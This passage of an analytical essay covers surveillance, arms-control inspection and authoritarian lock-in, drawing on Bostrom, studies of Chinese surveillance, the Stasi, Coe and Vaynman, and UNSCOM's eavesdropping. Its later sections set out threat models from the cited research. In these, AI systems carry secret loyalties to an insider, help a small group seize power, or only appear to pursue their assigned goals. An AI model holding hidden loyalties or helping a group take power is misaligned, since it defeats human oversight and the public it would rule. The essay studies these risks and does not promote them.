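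Selective prosecution is less conspicuous. Nearly everyone breaks some rule over several years of continuous recording. The prosecutor charges the engineer with a tax offence that she did commit, and an honest court convicts her on genuine evidence. To prove bias, her lawyer would have to show that thousands of people did the same thing and were not prosecuted, but only the operator has the recordings that would show this.

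The judge and the arresting officers wear tags too. In Bostrom's design, software and human supervisors monitor the officers closely to prevent abuse, but this would also show their superiors which officers sympathize with the engineer or hesitate before an arrest. A minister who wanted to restore elections would have to raise the idea with other ministers within range of the tags' microphones. In this country, information and force do protect those in power from removal, mainly because the system monitors officials as closely as everyone else and nobody outside the government decides what counts as a violation.

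### Systems that lack an ingredient

An inspectorate without police has little power beyond the information it gathers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can discover that a country is hiding nuclear material, but it can only report this to governments. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors like these pose little danger to anyone's liberty, but they can't stop a determined violator by themselves. This supports the second premise, although someone else can supply the force to act on their findings.

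A security service with files on politicians is harder to judge. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents, and collected damaging information about public figures. It is uncertain how much of his long tenure he owed to the files, since he was also popular for decades. Information about rivals probably helped protect him from removal, but he never had the authority to define crimes, and independent courts still tried the people his agents arrested. His personal power ended when he died, and in 1976 Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

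A body that could switch off computing hardware would have an unusual kind of power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would have to approve any that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they expect less of that risk under it than on the current trajectory.

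Such a body could stop a company's training run, but control over chips would not allow it to jail the company's founder or read a politician's letters. Two things could make it more powerful. First, the proposal also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, and the coalition would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, so it would have to watch some people as well as machines. Second, the power to switch off hardware grows as a society comes to depend on that hardware. If AI systems ran the police, the banks and the electricity grid, whoever could switch them off could threaten the government.

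### What would enforce Bostrom's limit

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" supports only the capacity to suppress, very reliably, activities strongly condemned by "a very large supermajority of the population (and of power-weighted domestic stakeholders)", not a general ability to suppress whatever a government dislikes. This plainly covers destroying a city but not demanding an election, so a system that kept to this limit would leave the engineer alone.

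The limit has gaps as a rule about what to forbid. A very large supermajority can form without the consent of anyone in a small minority. In 1933, Jews made up less than 1 per cent of Germany's population, so even a 99 per cent majority could have excluded all of them. The wording also matters, because nearly everyone condemns terrorism but people disagree about which acts are terrorism. The words in brackets appear to give powerful groups a veto as well. If both conditions apply, the system could ignore embezzlement by generals, which most citizens condemn but most generals might not.

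Nothing in the Panopticon Bostrom describes would enforce the supermajority limit. The software compares what people do with a list of suspicious activities, and it could learn to recognize someone folding leaflets as readily as someone assembling a bomb. No part of the system measures how many citizens agree with the list. The government could hold a vote on each entry, but people who think the authorities might see how they vote have a reason to endorse whatever the government wants, so the result would be weaker evidence that a supermajority agrees. The operator can listen to private conversations and might know what people really think, but it is the party the limit is supposed to restrain.

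Bostrom suggests a design in which the system can operate only if several independent stakeholders permit it. This would at least build a restraint into the system, though stakeholders who all belong to the same elite could consent to things the public would reject.

### Digital surveillance in China

No country has a complete Panopticon, but China has introduced parts of one in stages, so researchers could compare places that had them with places that did not yet. Xu theorizes that a ruler who can't identify the most determined opponents spends money on public services to keep moderate citizens from joining them. Once surveillance reveals who these opponents are, arresting them is cheaper than providing those services. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

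The first phase of the Golden Shield Project linked population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. In 2006, the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing it, and Xu treats the other 280 or so as unfinished. Using budgets from about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007, Xu finds that security spending rose 11.6 per cent more where the system was complete. A second method, adjusting for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu regards these as upper and lower bounds on the true effect. Prefectures that won awards may have had keener police forces, which would have spent more anyway. The statistical adjustments reduce this problem. The data also cover only the first two years after the system's completion in 2005.

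The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. On average, each pilot county then had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have. Since the average county had only 0.13, Xu describes this as almost a doubling. That average implies only about 370 prisoners a year nationwide, so the data probably include only the best-documented cases. The result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, are excluded. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, as the theory predicts.

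By 2017, the difference in political prisoners between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu offers two possible reasons: the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or citizens may have learned to hide from the cameras. The data are not enough to tell which is right. In the first case, surveillance left fewer opponents to arrest, and in the second, its effect wore off within several years.

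In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Their data included 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts, according to TerraDaily. Police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can make protests more likely but isn't affected by police purchases. They tested whether weather that encourages protests led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition.

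An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest version of the analysis, but it is stronger in versions that control for population. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. Facial recognition bought by other government agencies did not reduce it either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects competent local government.

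These effects are substantial, but much of the unrest still happened. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability has rested mainly on AI so far. They did find that repression helped the industry that supplies it. A company was producing 48.6 per cent more software, including commercial products, within two years of a first contract from police in an area with recent unrest. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression by an autocracy usually weakens innovation, but here that effect seems to have been small or absent.

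Technology also helps people organize protests, so it could strengthen or weaken a dictatorship overall. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a game-theoretic model that includes both effects and lets the government repress opponents before they act. In the model, technological progress need not weaken authoritarian control and may strengthen it. Together with the Chinese studies, this supports the claim that surveillance makes a government safer. None of these studies tested the much stronger claim that nobody could remove the government any longer.

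### Why the Stasi did not save East Germany

East Germany, the best-known surveillance state of the twentieth century, collapsed in a few months. In 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a population of a little over 16 million, or roughly one person in every 60. It had files on much of the population and had infiltrated opposition groups. On 9 October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of police, soldiers and militia members were waiting, but nobody gave them a clear order to stop the march by force, and they held back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened, and in January 1990 protesters occupied the Stasi's headquarters.

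One explanation is that dictators receive bad information. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a totalitarian state, people are afraid to report bad news because warning of a disaster sounds like criticism, which sounds disloyal. He cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler, who ensured his defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan adds that this makes totalitarian rule worse at preventing other catastrophes. If he is right, a monitoring system that frightened its staff might fail at the job that justified building it.

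Digital surveillance could partly solve the problem of subordinates who are afraid to report bad news, since it relies less on them for information. But Stalin already had evidence that Germany was about to invade in 1941 and refused to believe it, and more surveillance would not have changed his mind. Poor reports were also only part of East Germany's difficulty. Stasi analysts described the growing discontent in 1989, but the leadership did little in response.

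The government lacked force it could rely on. In 1953, Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising against it. In 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not use his troops to save it, and its own forces did not want to fire on such large crowds. That year, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. The Stasi had enormous amounts of information, and the government could define crimes as it pleased, but the third ingredient, reliable force, failed, and the fourth failed with it.

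A modern security service has software that can search more recordings than the Stasi's 280,000 people could have reviewed. It can also use cameras, which may cause less resentment than a network of informants because they don't require anyone to betray a friend. These advantages would not have helped much in Leipzig. Once 70,000 people were in the street, the government needed people willing to shoot, and identifying more of the marchers would not have made anyone willing.

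### How tyrannies end

Dictatorships have ended in five main ways. Mass protests brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979, and army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in a coup in 1974. Spain became a democracy after Franco died and his chosen successor changed course. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Emigration rarely topples a government by itself, but it helped topple East Germany's. A ruler who wants permanent power has to prevent all five, and surveillance prevents some of them much better than others.

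Surveillance is most effective against coups, because plotters are few and depend on secrecy. Officers who want to overthrow a ruler must find out which colleagues would join them without being discovered, and they must do this in the profession the ruler watches most closely. Seizing the instruments of power isn't enough, either. When hardliners tried to take power from Gorbachev in August 1991, the head of the KGB was among them, and Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup collapsed within three days, in large part because soldiers would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament.

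Revolts begin in the open or spread too fast for secrecy to matter, so they are harder to prevent. They usually succeed when some of those who serve the regime change sides. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital tools give protesters fewer opportunities to encourage such defections and make public life easier for the state to monitor. The Chinese evidence suggests that these tools can make unrest less common, but if a very large crowd still forms, the regime depends on people obeying its orders to disperse it.

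Ticket alerts and identity checks make it easier to stop people from leaving, although emigrants also need a country that will let them in. A government that watches its citizens gains little protection from a foreign army, but one with nuclear weapons is already largely safe from foreign defeat.

Caplan considers succession the most important way that totalitarian rule can end. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he argues that totalitarian states need successors who believe in the system if they are to last. But as long as freer countries exist, these states have to expose potential successors to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind their rivals. Surveillance can help a ruler reject candidates who doubt the system, but it can't guarantee what the chosen heir will do once in charge, because nobody will have the power to punish him. Gorbachev, for example, rose through the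 Communist Party under KGB surveillance, then loosened the party's control over the country after becoming its leader.

Caplan therefore sees the main technological danger in anything that solves the problem of succession, and the main political danger in movement towards world government. A world government could not be defeated by a foreign power, and its people would have no other country to flee to. Its future leaders would also have less reason to reform, because they would never see a freer or richer society elsewhere. World government would have these effects even if surveillance did not improve.

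In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about half a per cent per century. He admits that the question involves a lot of guesswork, so the figure is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger. He also argues that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for a greater threat. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours stresses the obstacles such a regime would face. The regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

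### Staff who cannot refuse

In both Leipzig and Moscow, a government or would-be government had security forces on the spot, but the people in those forces did not do what it needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse or expose the plan. If AI systems could do their work, a few people might be enough.

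*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people later trust with important work. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks. The paper is mainly about how a group could take power, including in established democracies, but personally loyal AI systems would also protect a ruler already in office.

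Such machines would remove a risk that surveillance leaves in place, which is that police or soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd of 70,000 because they sympathize with it or have relatives in it. Automation also reduces the number of people a ruler depends on. Beraja and colleagues found an early and much milder version of this. In the year after Chinese police departments bought facial recognition, they hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. These forces still needed people to make arrests, so the finding shows at most the direction of change.

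If a ruler replaced 100,000 soldiers with machines, coups would become harder for officers but perhaps easier for engineers. The ruler would no longer have to worry about what the soldiers think, but would have to trust whoever built and maintained the machines. An insider who had secretly programmed the machines to obey him could take over the whole force at once. The new ruler would inherit the same machinery, so the people being watched would be no better off.

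Automated staff might also tell the ruler the truth more often, since they have no families or careers to protect. But the ruler chooses how to train them. A ruler who kept rejecting systems that reported unwelcome news might end up with systems that avoid reporting it, for much the same reason that Stalin's subordinates did.

None of this solves the problem of succession while the ruler is a mortal human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might solve it. An institution could record its goals digitally, in as much detail as it liked, and use error correction to keep the record intact. It could then build AGI systems to pursue those goals, and use stored copies of earlier versions to check whether later ones had drifted. Keeping copies in many places would protect the institution against accidents and natural disasters.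 The paper concludes that the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The argument is that this is technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. It depends on developers being able to build systems that faithfully pursue the goals they are given. If the systems only appeared to do so, the ruler would have created a very long-lived institution with goals that nobody chose. The same reasoning applies to good goals as well as bad ones, so a constitution that required free elections might become equally hard to overturn.

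How long control can last at the extreme also depends on the rest of the world. In the paper's scenario, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the strength to defend itself. A ruler who used AGI to control a single country would be in a weaker position. That ruler might have nothing to fear from voters, soldiers or heirs, but foreign governments with their own AI systems could still defeat the country in war, take in its exiles or grow richer and stronger than it.

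## How inspection gives one state an advantage over another

Foreign governments may be the last check on a ruler who faces no threat at home. A system that monitors dangerous technology everywhere could weaken this check, because inspectors who search a country for forbidden weapons also learn how it would defend itself. CIA analysts described the problem in 1951, while considering a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and verify each other's armed forces. They wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide anything but would also expose more American secrets. Each side would inevitably pick up "collateral" information about the other's weapons, training and economy.

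Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely let inspectors in because the inspections themselves would be dangerous. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could often keep the same balance of power for less money. If fear of cheating were the only obstacle, they could remove it by letting inspectors in.

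### A bargain between two states

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A may respond. In each period, A either acts against B or offers it a peaceful settlement of the issues they dispute. Acting could mean invading, bombing a few sites, helping B's opposition or building up A's own forces. The model treats all of these alike because each is costly and meant to preserve A's power relative to B's. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. A may fail to detect an investment, but it never detects one by mistake.

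Without a deal, B stays closed to inspection and invests in arms. A knows that B will arm, so B's secrecy only denies A information that would be useful in a fight. Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence that a state is breaking a promise.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. If A's own spies could detect cheating often enough, inspectors would be unnecessary. Otherwise B has to open up, and the deal must meet two conditions. The first ensures that B would not gain by arming in secret:

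δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

The right side is what B expects to gain from one secret attempt, minus the cost of the attempt. On the left, S is the value that the deal adds for both sides together, or 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B, where 1/(1 − δ) is the total value available over all periods and V_p^A and V_p^B are what A and B each get once A punishes B. The expression in square brackets is the chance that B loses its reward, either because the attempt succeeds, which everyone notices, or because it fails and A detects it.

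The second condition ensures that A and B would not both need more than the deal can give them to keep it:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_o^A is what A would get by striking or out-arming B while B is open to inspection. The terms after it are what B would get by closing itself to inspection and arming, where V_c^B is B's value without a deal and the 1 stands for the period already under way. More openness raises τ_o, the chance of detection, which helps to meet the first condition, but it may also raise W_o^A, which makes the second harder to meet.

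The following values are invented for illustration. The two cases differ only in how much the inspections help A in a conflict.

| Symbol | Meaning | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of that investment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| τ_c | Chance that A detects it while B is closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
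| τ_o | Chance that A detects it while B is open | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | Values of conflict while B is closed | 5.5, 4 | 5.5, 4 |
| W_n^B | B's value of conflict once newly armed | 8 | 8 |
| W_o^A, W_o^B | Values of conflict while B is open | 5.6, 3.9 | 6, 3.5 |

The total value is 10. With these numbers, A would attack if there were no deal, so V_c^B is 4. A would do even better by attacking while B is open, so V_p^A and V_p^B equal W_o^A and W_o^B. Spying alone detects too little to support a deal without inspections. In the mild case, both conditions hold (0.37 ≥ 0.27 and 9.90 ≤ 10), so a deal exists. In the severe case, the first condition holds (0.37 ≥ 0.31) but the second fails (10.26 > 10). The inspectors would catch enough cheating, but A could gain so much from what they learned that no settlement would satisfy both sides.

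Lighter inspections would still not satisfy both conditions in the severe case. If A's military advantage grows in proportion to the improvement in detection, the first condition would require a detection chance of at least 60 per cent, and the second would allow at most 51 per cent.

If inspection revealed only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Good enough monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would avoid the losses from a conflict. This result assumes that both sides know all the values in the table, which real governments have to guess.

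### Battleships, silos and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War superpowers, and the United States and Iraq. Between the wars, governments limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Nobody had to inspect dockyards, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one "from one source or another" before long. But civilians could quickly become soldiers, and airliner factories could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, as Allied inspectors had shown in defeated Germany. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused because its war stocks had become dangerously low and it was relying on secrecy.

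This case fits the model only loosely, because Britain was worried about what France would learn, and France was not a rival planning to exploit the weakness. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and a promise from a country with empty arsenals would have been worth little. Inspection can apparently harm a state even when the inspector is friendly.

During the Cold War, what each superpower could see from outside the other's territory largely determined which weapons they agreed to limit. The 1964 missile freeze failed partly because the Soviet Union refused inspections. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that American officials privately disliked the prospect of Soviet inspectors too, partly because they might learn about American warheads. Satellites later made inspectors unnecessary but could count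 launchers more reliably than missiles, so the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves.

Satellites could not track intermediate-range missiles, which were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. They later asked for access to a single production facility. The Soviets made the banned SS-20 missile in the same plant as the permitted SS-25, which looked similar, so the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the SS-25's design. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

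The sensor made inspection safer, but Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals feared embarrassment more than any real military danger. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement for economic and political reasons too, which made him more likely to judge its risks acceptable. It is therefore hard to know how much the new inspection design achieved by itself.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the fear of exposure obstructed some agreements in each setting, but they do not show that it caused all of that spending.

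### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, a dispute over a nuclear test ban seemed to be about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three and Washington was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

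The Soviets also saw each visit as an opportunity for inspectors to spy. They had argued in earlier test-ban talks that compulsory inspections would endanger state security. Coe and Vaynman quote a top-secret American paper from 1963 which acknowledged that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and so improve America's ability to attack Soviet forces.

Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate. Neither followed from seismology. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. They would presumably choose better than that, but some doubt would remain.

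The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number. Later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, the one category that required intrusive inspection. Both continued to test underground for more than 25 years.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, oversee their destruction, and monitor Iraqi sites over the long term so that the weapons programmes did not restart. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's mandate did not include spying on Iraq's ordinary armed forces or overthrowing Saddam Hussein. But it depended on governments for experts and equipment, and the United States, one of the main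 contributors, was trying to get him overthrown.

It was also hard to investigate the forbidden weapons without learning about Saddam's security, because the Special Security Office hid the weapons programmes and was in charge of protecting him. An inspector who learned how its officers communicated would learn something about both.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about Shake the Tree, the first of two eavesdropping operations. According to TIME, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and leading inspector, persuaded the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. The aim was to discover how Iraqi security units were hiding weapons. In 1996 and 1997, couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, as Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. Ritter said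 the Americans took control of the operation in March 1998. He also told Vest and Madsen (1999) that Britain withdrew its personnel when the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data.

The public learned of this operation in January 1999. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration passed on the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials described the extra intelligence as a by-product and blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard both the weapons and the regime. They denied using UNSCOM to undermine Saddam.

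Two months later, Gellman (1999) described an operation that was much harder to defend. UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, which included video cameras, covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. From March 1996, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. Anonymous American sources said that the technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had little to do with forbidden weapons. The sources also said that Washington hid the operation from UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler.

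Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. The detail in Gellman's account makes it credible, but the government never confirmed it as it had confirmed the first operation.

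Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, but not because of these reports. The inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Arkin (1999) noted in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that one of the main targets on the first night was the place where Saddam slept. The UN secretary-general's office had hired Arkin to look into the spying allegations. He later wrote, in an account reproduced on the blog emptywheel, that the eavesdropping had been good enough to map Saddam's inner circle and choose targets.

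The reports made it harder to send inspectors back. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the system was becoming less likely to survive. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler did not seek another term. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring. But according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel wanted UN employees to replace experts on loan from governments wherever possible, and monitoring to serve only the Security Council's resolutions. The Council replaced UNSCOM that December. The new commission's inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002, four months before the American-led invasion.

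Investigators later found that Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam's officials had obstructed inspectors mostly at his palaces and the offices of his security service, and captured recordings show them discussing the danger to the regime. American leaders took this obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspections had not threatened Saddam. That is probably too confident, because American law had endorsed efforts to remove him since 1998, and proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied a government that wanted him gone for other reasons.

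### When new sensors help

Better sensors can find more cheating with fewer people on the ground, but whether they solve the problem depends on how states use them, as Vaynman (2021) explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A sensor that works from outside a country makes agreements easier because the other side could use it for spying anyway, so an agreement that relies on it adds no new danger. A government can also publish commercial satellite pictures to prove a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can see.

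For inspections inside a country, much depends on what Vaynman calls *demonstrable control*, the inspected state's ability to limit what a device collects and to check that the limit is working. States can agree on a fixed camera's resolution and field of view, but a human inspector can turn her head, and her hosts cannot find out what she remembers even if they confiscate her notes.

New technology also affects concealment. Inspectors need more access if it helps a state hide violations, but a state that can better protect unrelated secrets can safely admit inspectors to more places. Vaynman expects most new methods of concealment to help hide both violations and unrelated secrets. She applied these ideas to four technologies.

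| Technology | How it could help | How it could hurt | Vaynman's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Frequent, cheap observation from outside | Knowing what satellites see helps a cheat to build decoys | Agreements more likely |
| Drones | Close observation of particular places | A drone on an agreed flight could collect more than its owner admits | Helpful from outside, harmful in agreed inspections |
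| Artificial intelligence | Faster analysis of pictures and signals | The inspected state can't tell what the other side will infer | Agreements less likely |
| 3D printing | Digital files can show what a factory has made | States can make banned parts quickly in small workshops | Mixed |

Drones and AI are difficult to use for inspection because a state may have to reveal how its system works to prove that it collects only what was agreed. Vaynman therefore suspects that negotiators will keep using ordinary cameras and human observers, because everyone understands what they can do. She also suggests that rivals could develop monitoring tools together. Her conclusions are forecasts, because when she wrote, satellites were the only one of these technologies explicitly included in an arms control agreement. She also gave considerable weight to AI's strange mistakes. As AI improves, those mistakes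 become less of a concern, but states have more reason to fear what it could infer.

### More secrets from the same data

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, develops this fear into an argument about feedback. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and to report how their chips are being used. A series of these reports, even if each looked harmless, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, power consumption and job advertisements, this information might reveal when a new model was due. Each side would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from records the other had stored.

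A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the original fear of spying. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but also makes it harder to say what a given piece of data might reveal. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. (He would slow the cycle by separating evidence of compliance from everything else.)

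The model can reproduce this result. In the mild case above, suppose better analysis raises the chance of detection from 80 to 90 per cent with the same inspections, but also raises A's value of conflict from 5.6 to 5.8 at B's expense. The left side of the second condition becomes 10.08, which is more than 10, so the deal collapses even though detection has improved.

But the two states could respond by reducing access. If better analysis let the inspectors detect 80 per cent of attempts from fewer visits, and A's value of conflict fell back to 5.6, the deal would survive. Better analysis of information gathered from outside might even make some inspections unnecessary. The outcome depends on whether analysis improves faster at catching cheating or at extracting secrets. Daley gives good reasons to worry about the secrets but no evidence that compares the two, and no agreement of the kind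 he imagines exists yet.

His strongest argument concerns stored records. In the model, B recovers its old position as soon as it cuts off access, but a real state can't take back information that its rival has already copied, so reducing access later may not undo the damage.

### When the advantage is decisive

Most of what inspectors learn would not let one state dominate another. The United States was vastly stronger than Iraq and had been listening to Saddam Hussein's guards, which helped it choose targets for the four-day bombing in 1998. But intelligence could not replace an army, and Saddam survived the bombing and remained in power until a full invasion in 2003.

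Information is more dangerous where a successful first strike would leave the victim unable to respond. Suppose a state has 100 mobile nuclear launchers and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of those it locates. If the attacker locates half of them, more than 50 survive. If it locates them all, about five survive, and these could still destroy several cities. If the state had only 20 launchers and the attacker located them all, the attacker would have a 36 per cent chance of destroying every one, assuming each strike succeeds or fails independently.

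An attacker's knowledge therefore has to be nearly complete and recent. A mobile launcher can move within hours, so a few inspections a year would reveal little about where to aim. Continuous monitoring would reveal much more, and the hardest cases in an offense-dominant world require it.

Giving both sides equal access does not remove this danger. If each could locate all of the other's launchers, neither would gain an advantage over the other, but each could disarm the other by striking first, as in Bostrom's safe first strike scenario. In a version of Coe and Vaynman's model where both states can arm and inspect each other, no deal exists if inspection is too dangerous for either state.

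Large computing clusters are different because they are already hard to hide. Inspectors would also learn which clusters do military work, how their chips are connected and where the bottlenecks are, all of which would help a saboteur. The value of sabotage depends on how long a lead in AI would last. If rivals usually caught up within a year or so, destroying a cluster would give the attacker a temporary advantage at the risk of war. If a short lead could become permanent, delaying a rival by a few months might decide the contest. Daley notes that the leader in such a race would have little reason to accept monitoring.

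### Why rivals would refuse a global monitor

Fear of exposure also makes a powerful global monitor harder to create. The greater the advantage an operator could gain by inspecting a state, the more reason that state has to keep inspectors out. States that can refuse are therefore unlikely to agree to a system that would give a rival decisive power.

Some states can't refuse inspection. The most intrusive inspections described here took place in Germany after 1918 and Iraq after 1991, when each country had just lost a war. When a reporter asked in 1999 whether spying through UNSCOM would damage arms control elsewhere, a State Department spokesman answered that Iraq was unique because other arrangements were voluntary. If a single state ever ran a global monitor, that state would probably have imposed it after a victory or from a position of overwhelming strength. Monitoring would then help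 it keep a dominance it had largely gained by other means.

If a shared danger arose, such as homemade bombs destroying cities, every government would lose more by refusing to cooperate, and some might accept inspections they would reject today. They would still want to know who received the information. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state had complied, provided both sides trusted it to be impartial and believed no spies had penetrated it. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council and had inspectors from many countries, yet both of its chairmen denied knowing of any antennas hidden in its relay stations.

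## How a limited system is widened or captured, and when to build it

Governments and citizens would more readily accept a monitor with a narrow mandate. But a mandate is only a rule about how people may use cameras, records and inspectors, and the rule is much easier to change than the equipment. UNSCOM's mandate covered forbidden weapons, but American intelligence also used the commission to listen to Saddam Hussein's guards. A system can grow from a narrow purpose towards general control in at least five ways: its owners add new purposes, a faction captures the operator, a government switches on a reserve capability in a crisis, an insider or intruder takes over access to it, or less democratic states copy it.

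### Ways out of a narrow mandate

Adding a purpose to a surveillance system usually costs little. If the High-tech Panopticon already records everyone in order to find bomb-makers, the police can use it to look for burglars too with new software and more officers, but no new cameras. A 2022 critique of Bostrom's hypothesis on the Effective Altruism Forum makes this point and adds that governments will be tempted to expand the system this way because preventing ordinary crime is so valuable. Bostrom expects consumer apps, targeted advertising and the prevention of child abuse and small-scale terrorism to make surveillance more intrusive. He thinks society could drift to within "one more turn of the screw" of the Panopticon without any great shock.

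Each extension to a new purpose may be reasonable by itself. Suppose each one saves a few hundred lives a year and adds half a percentage point to the risk of permanent misrule. A legislature might approve ten of them one at a time, though it would have rejected a single proposal that added five points.

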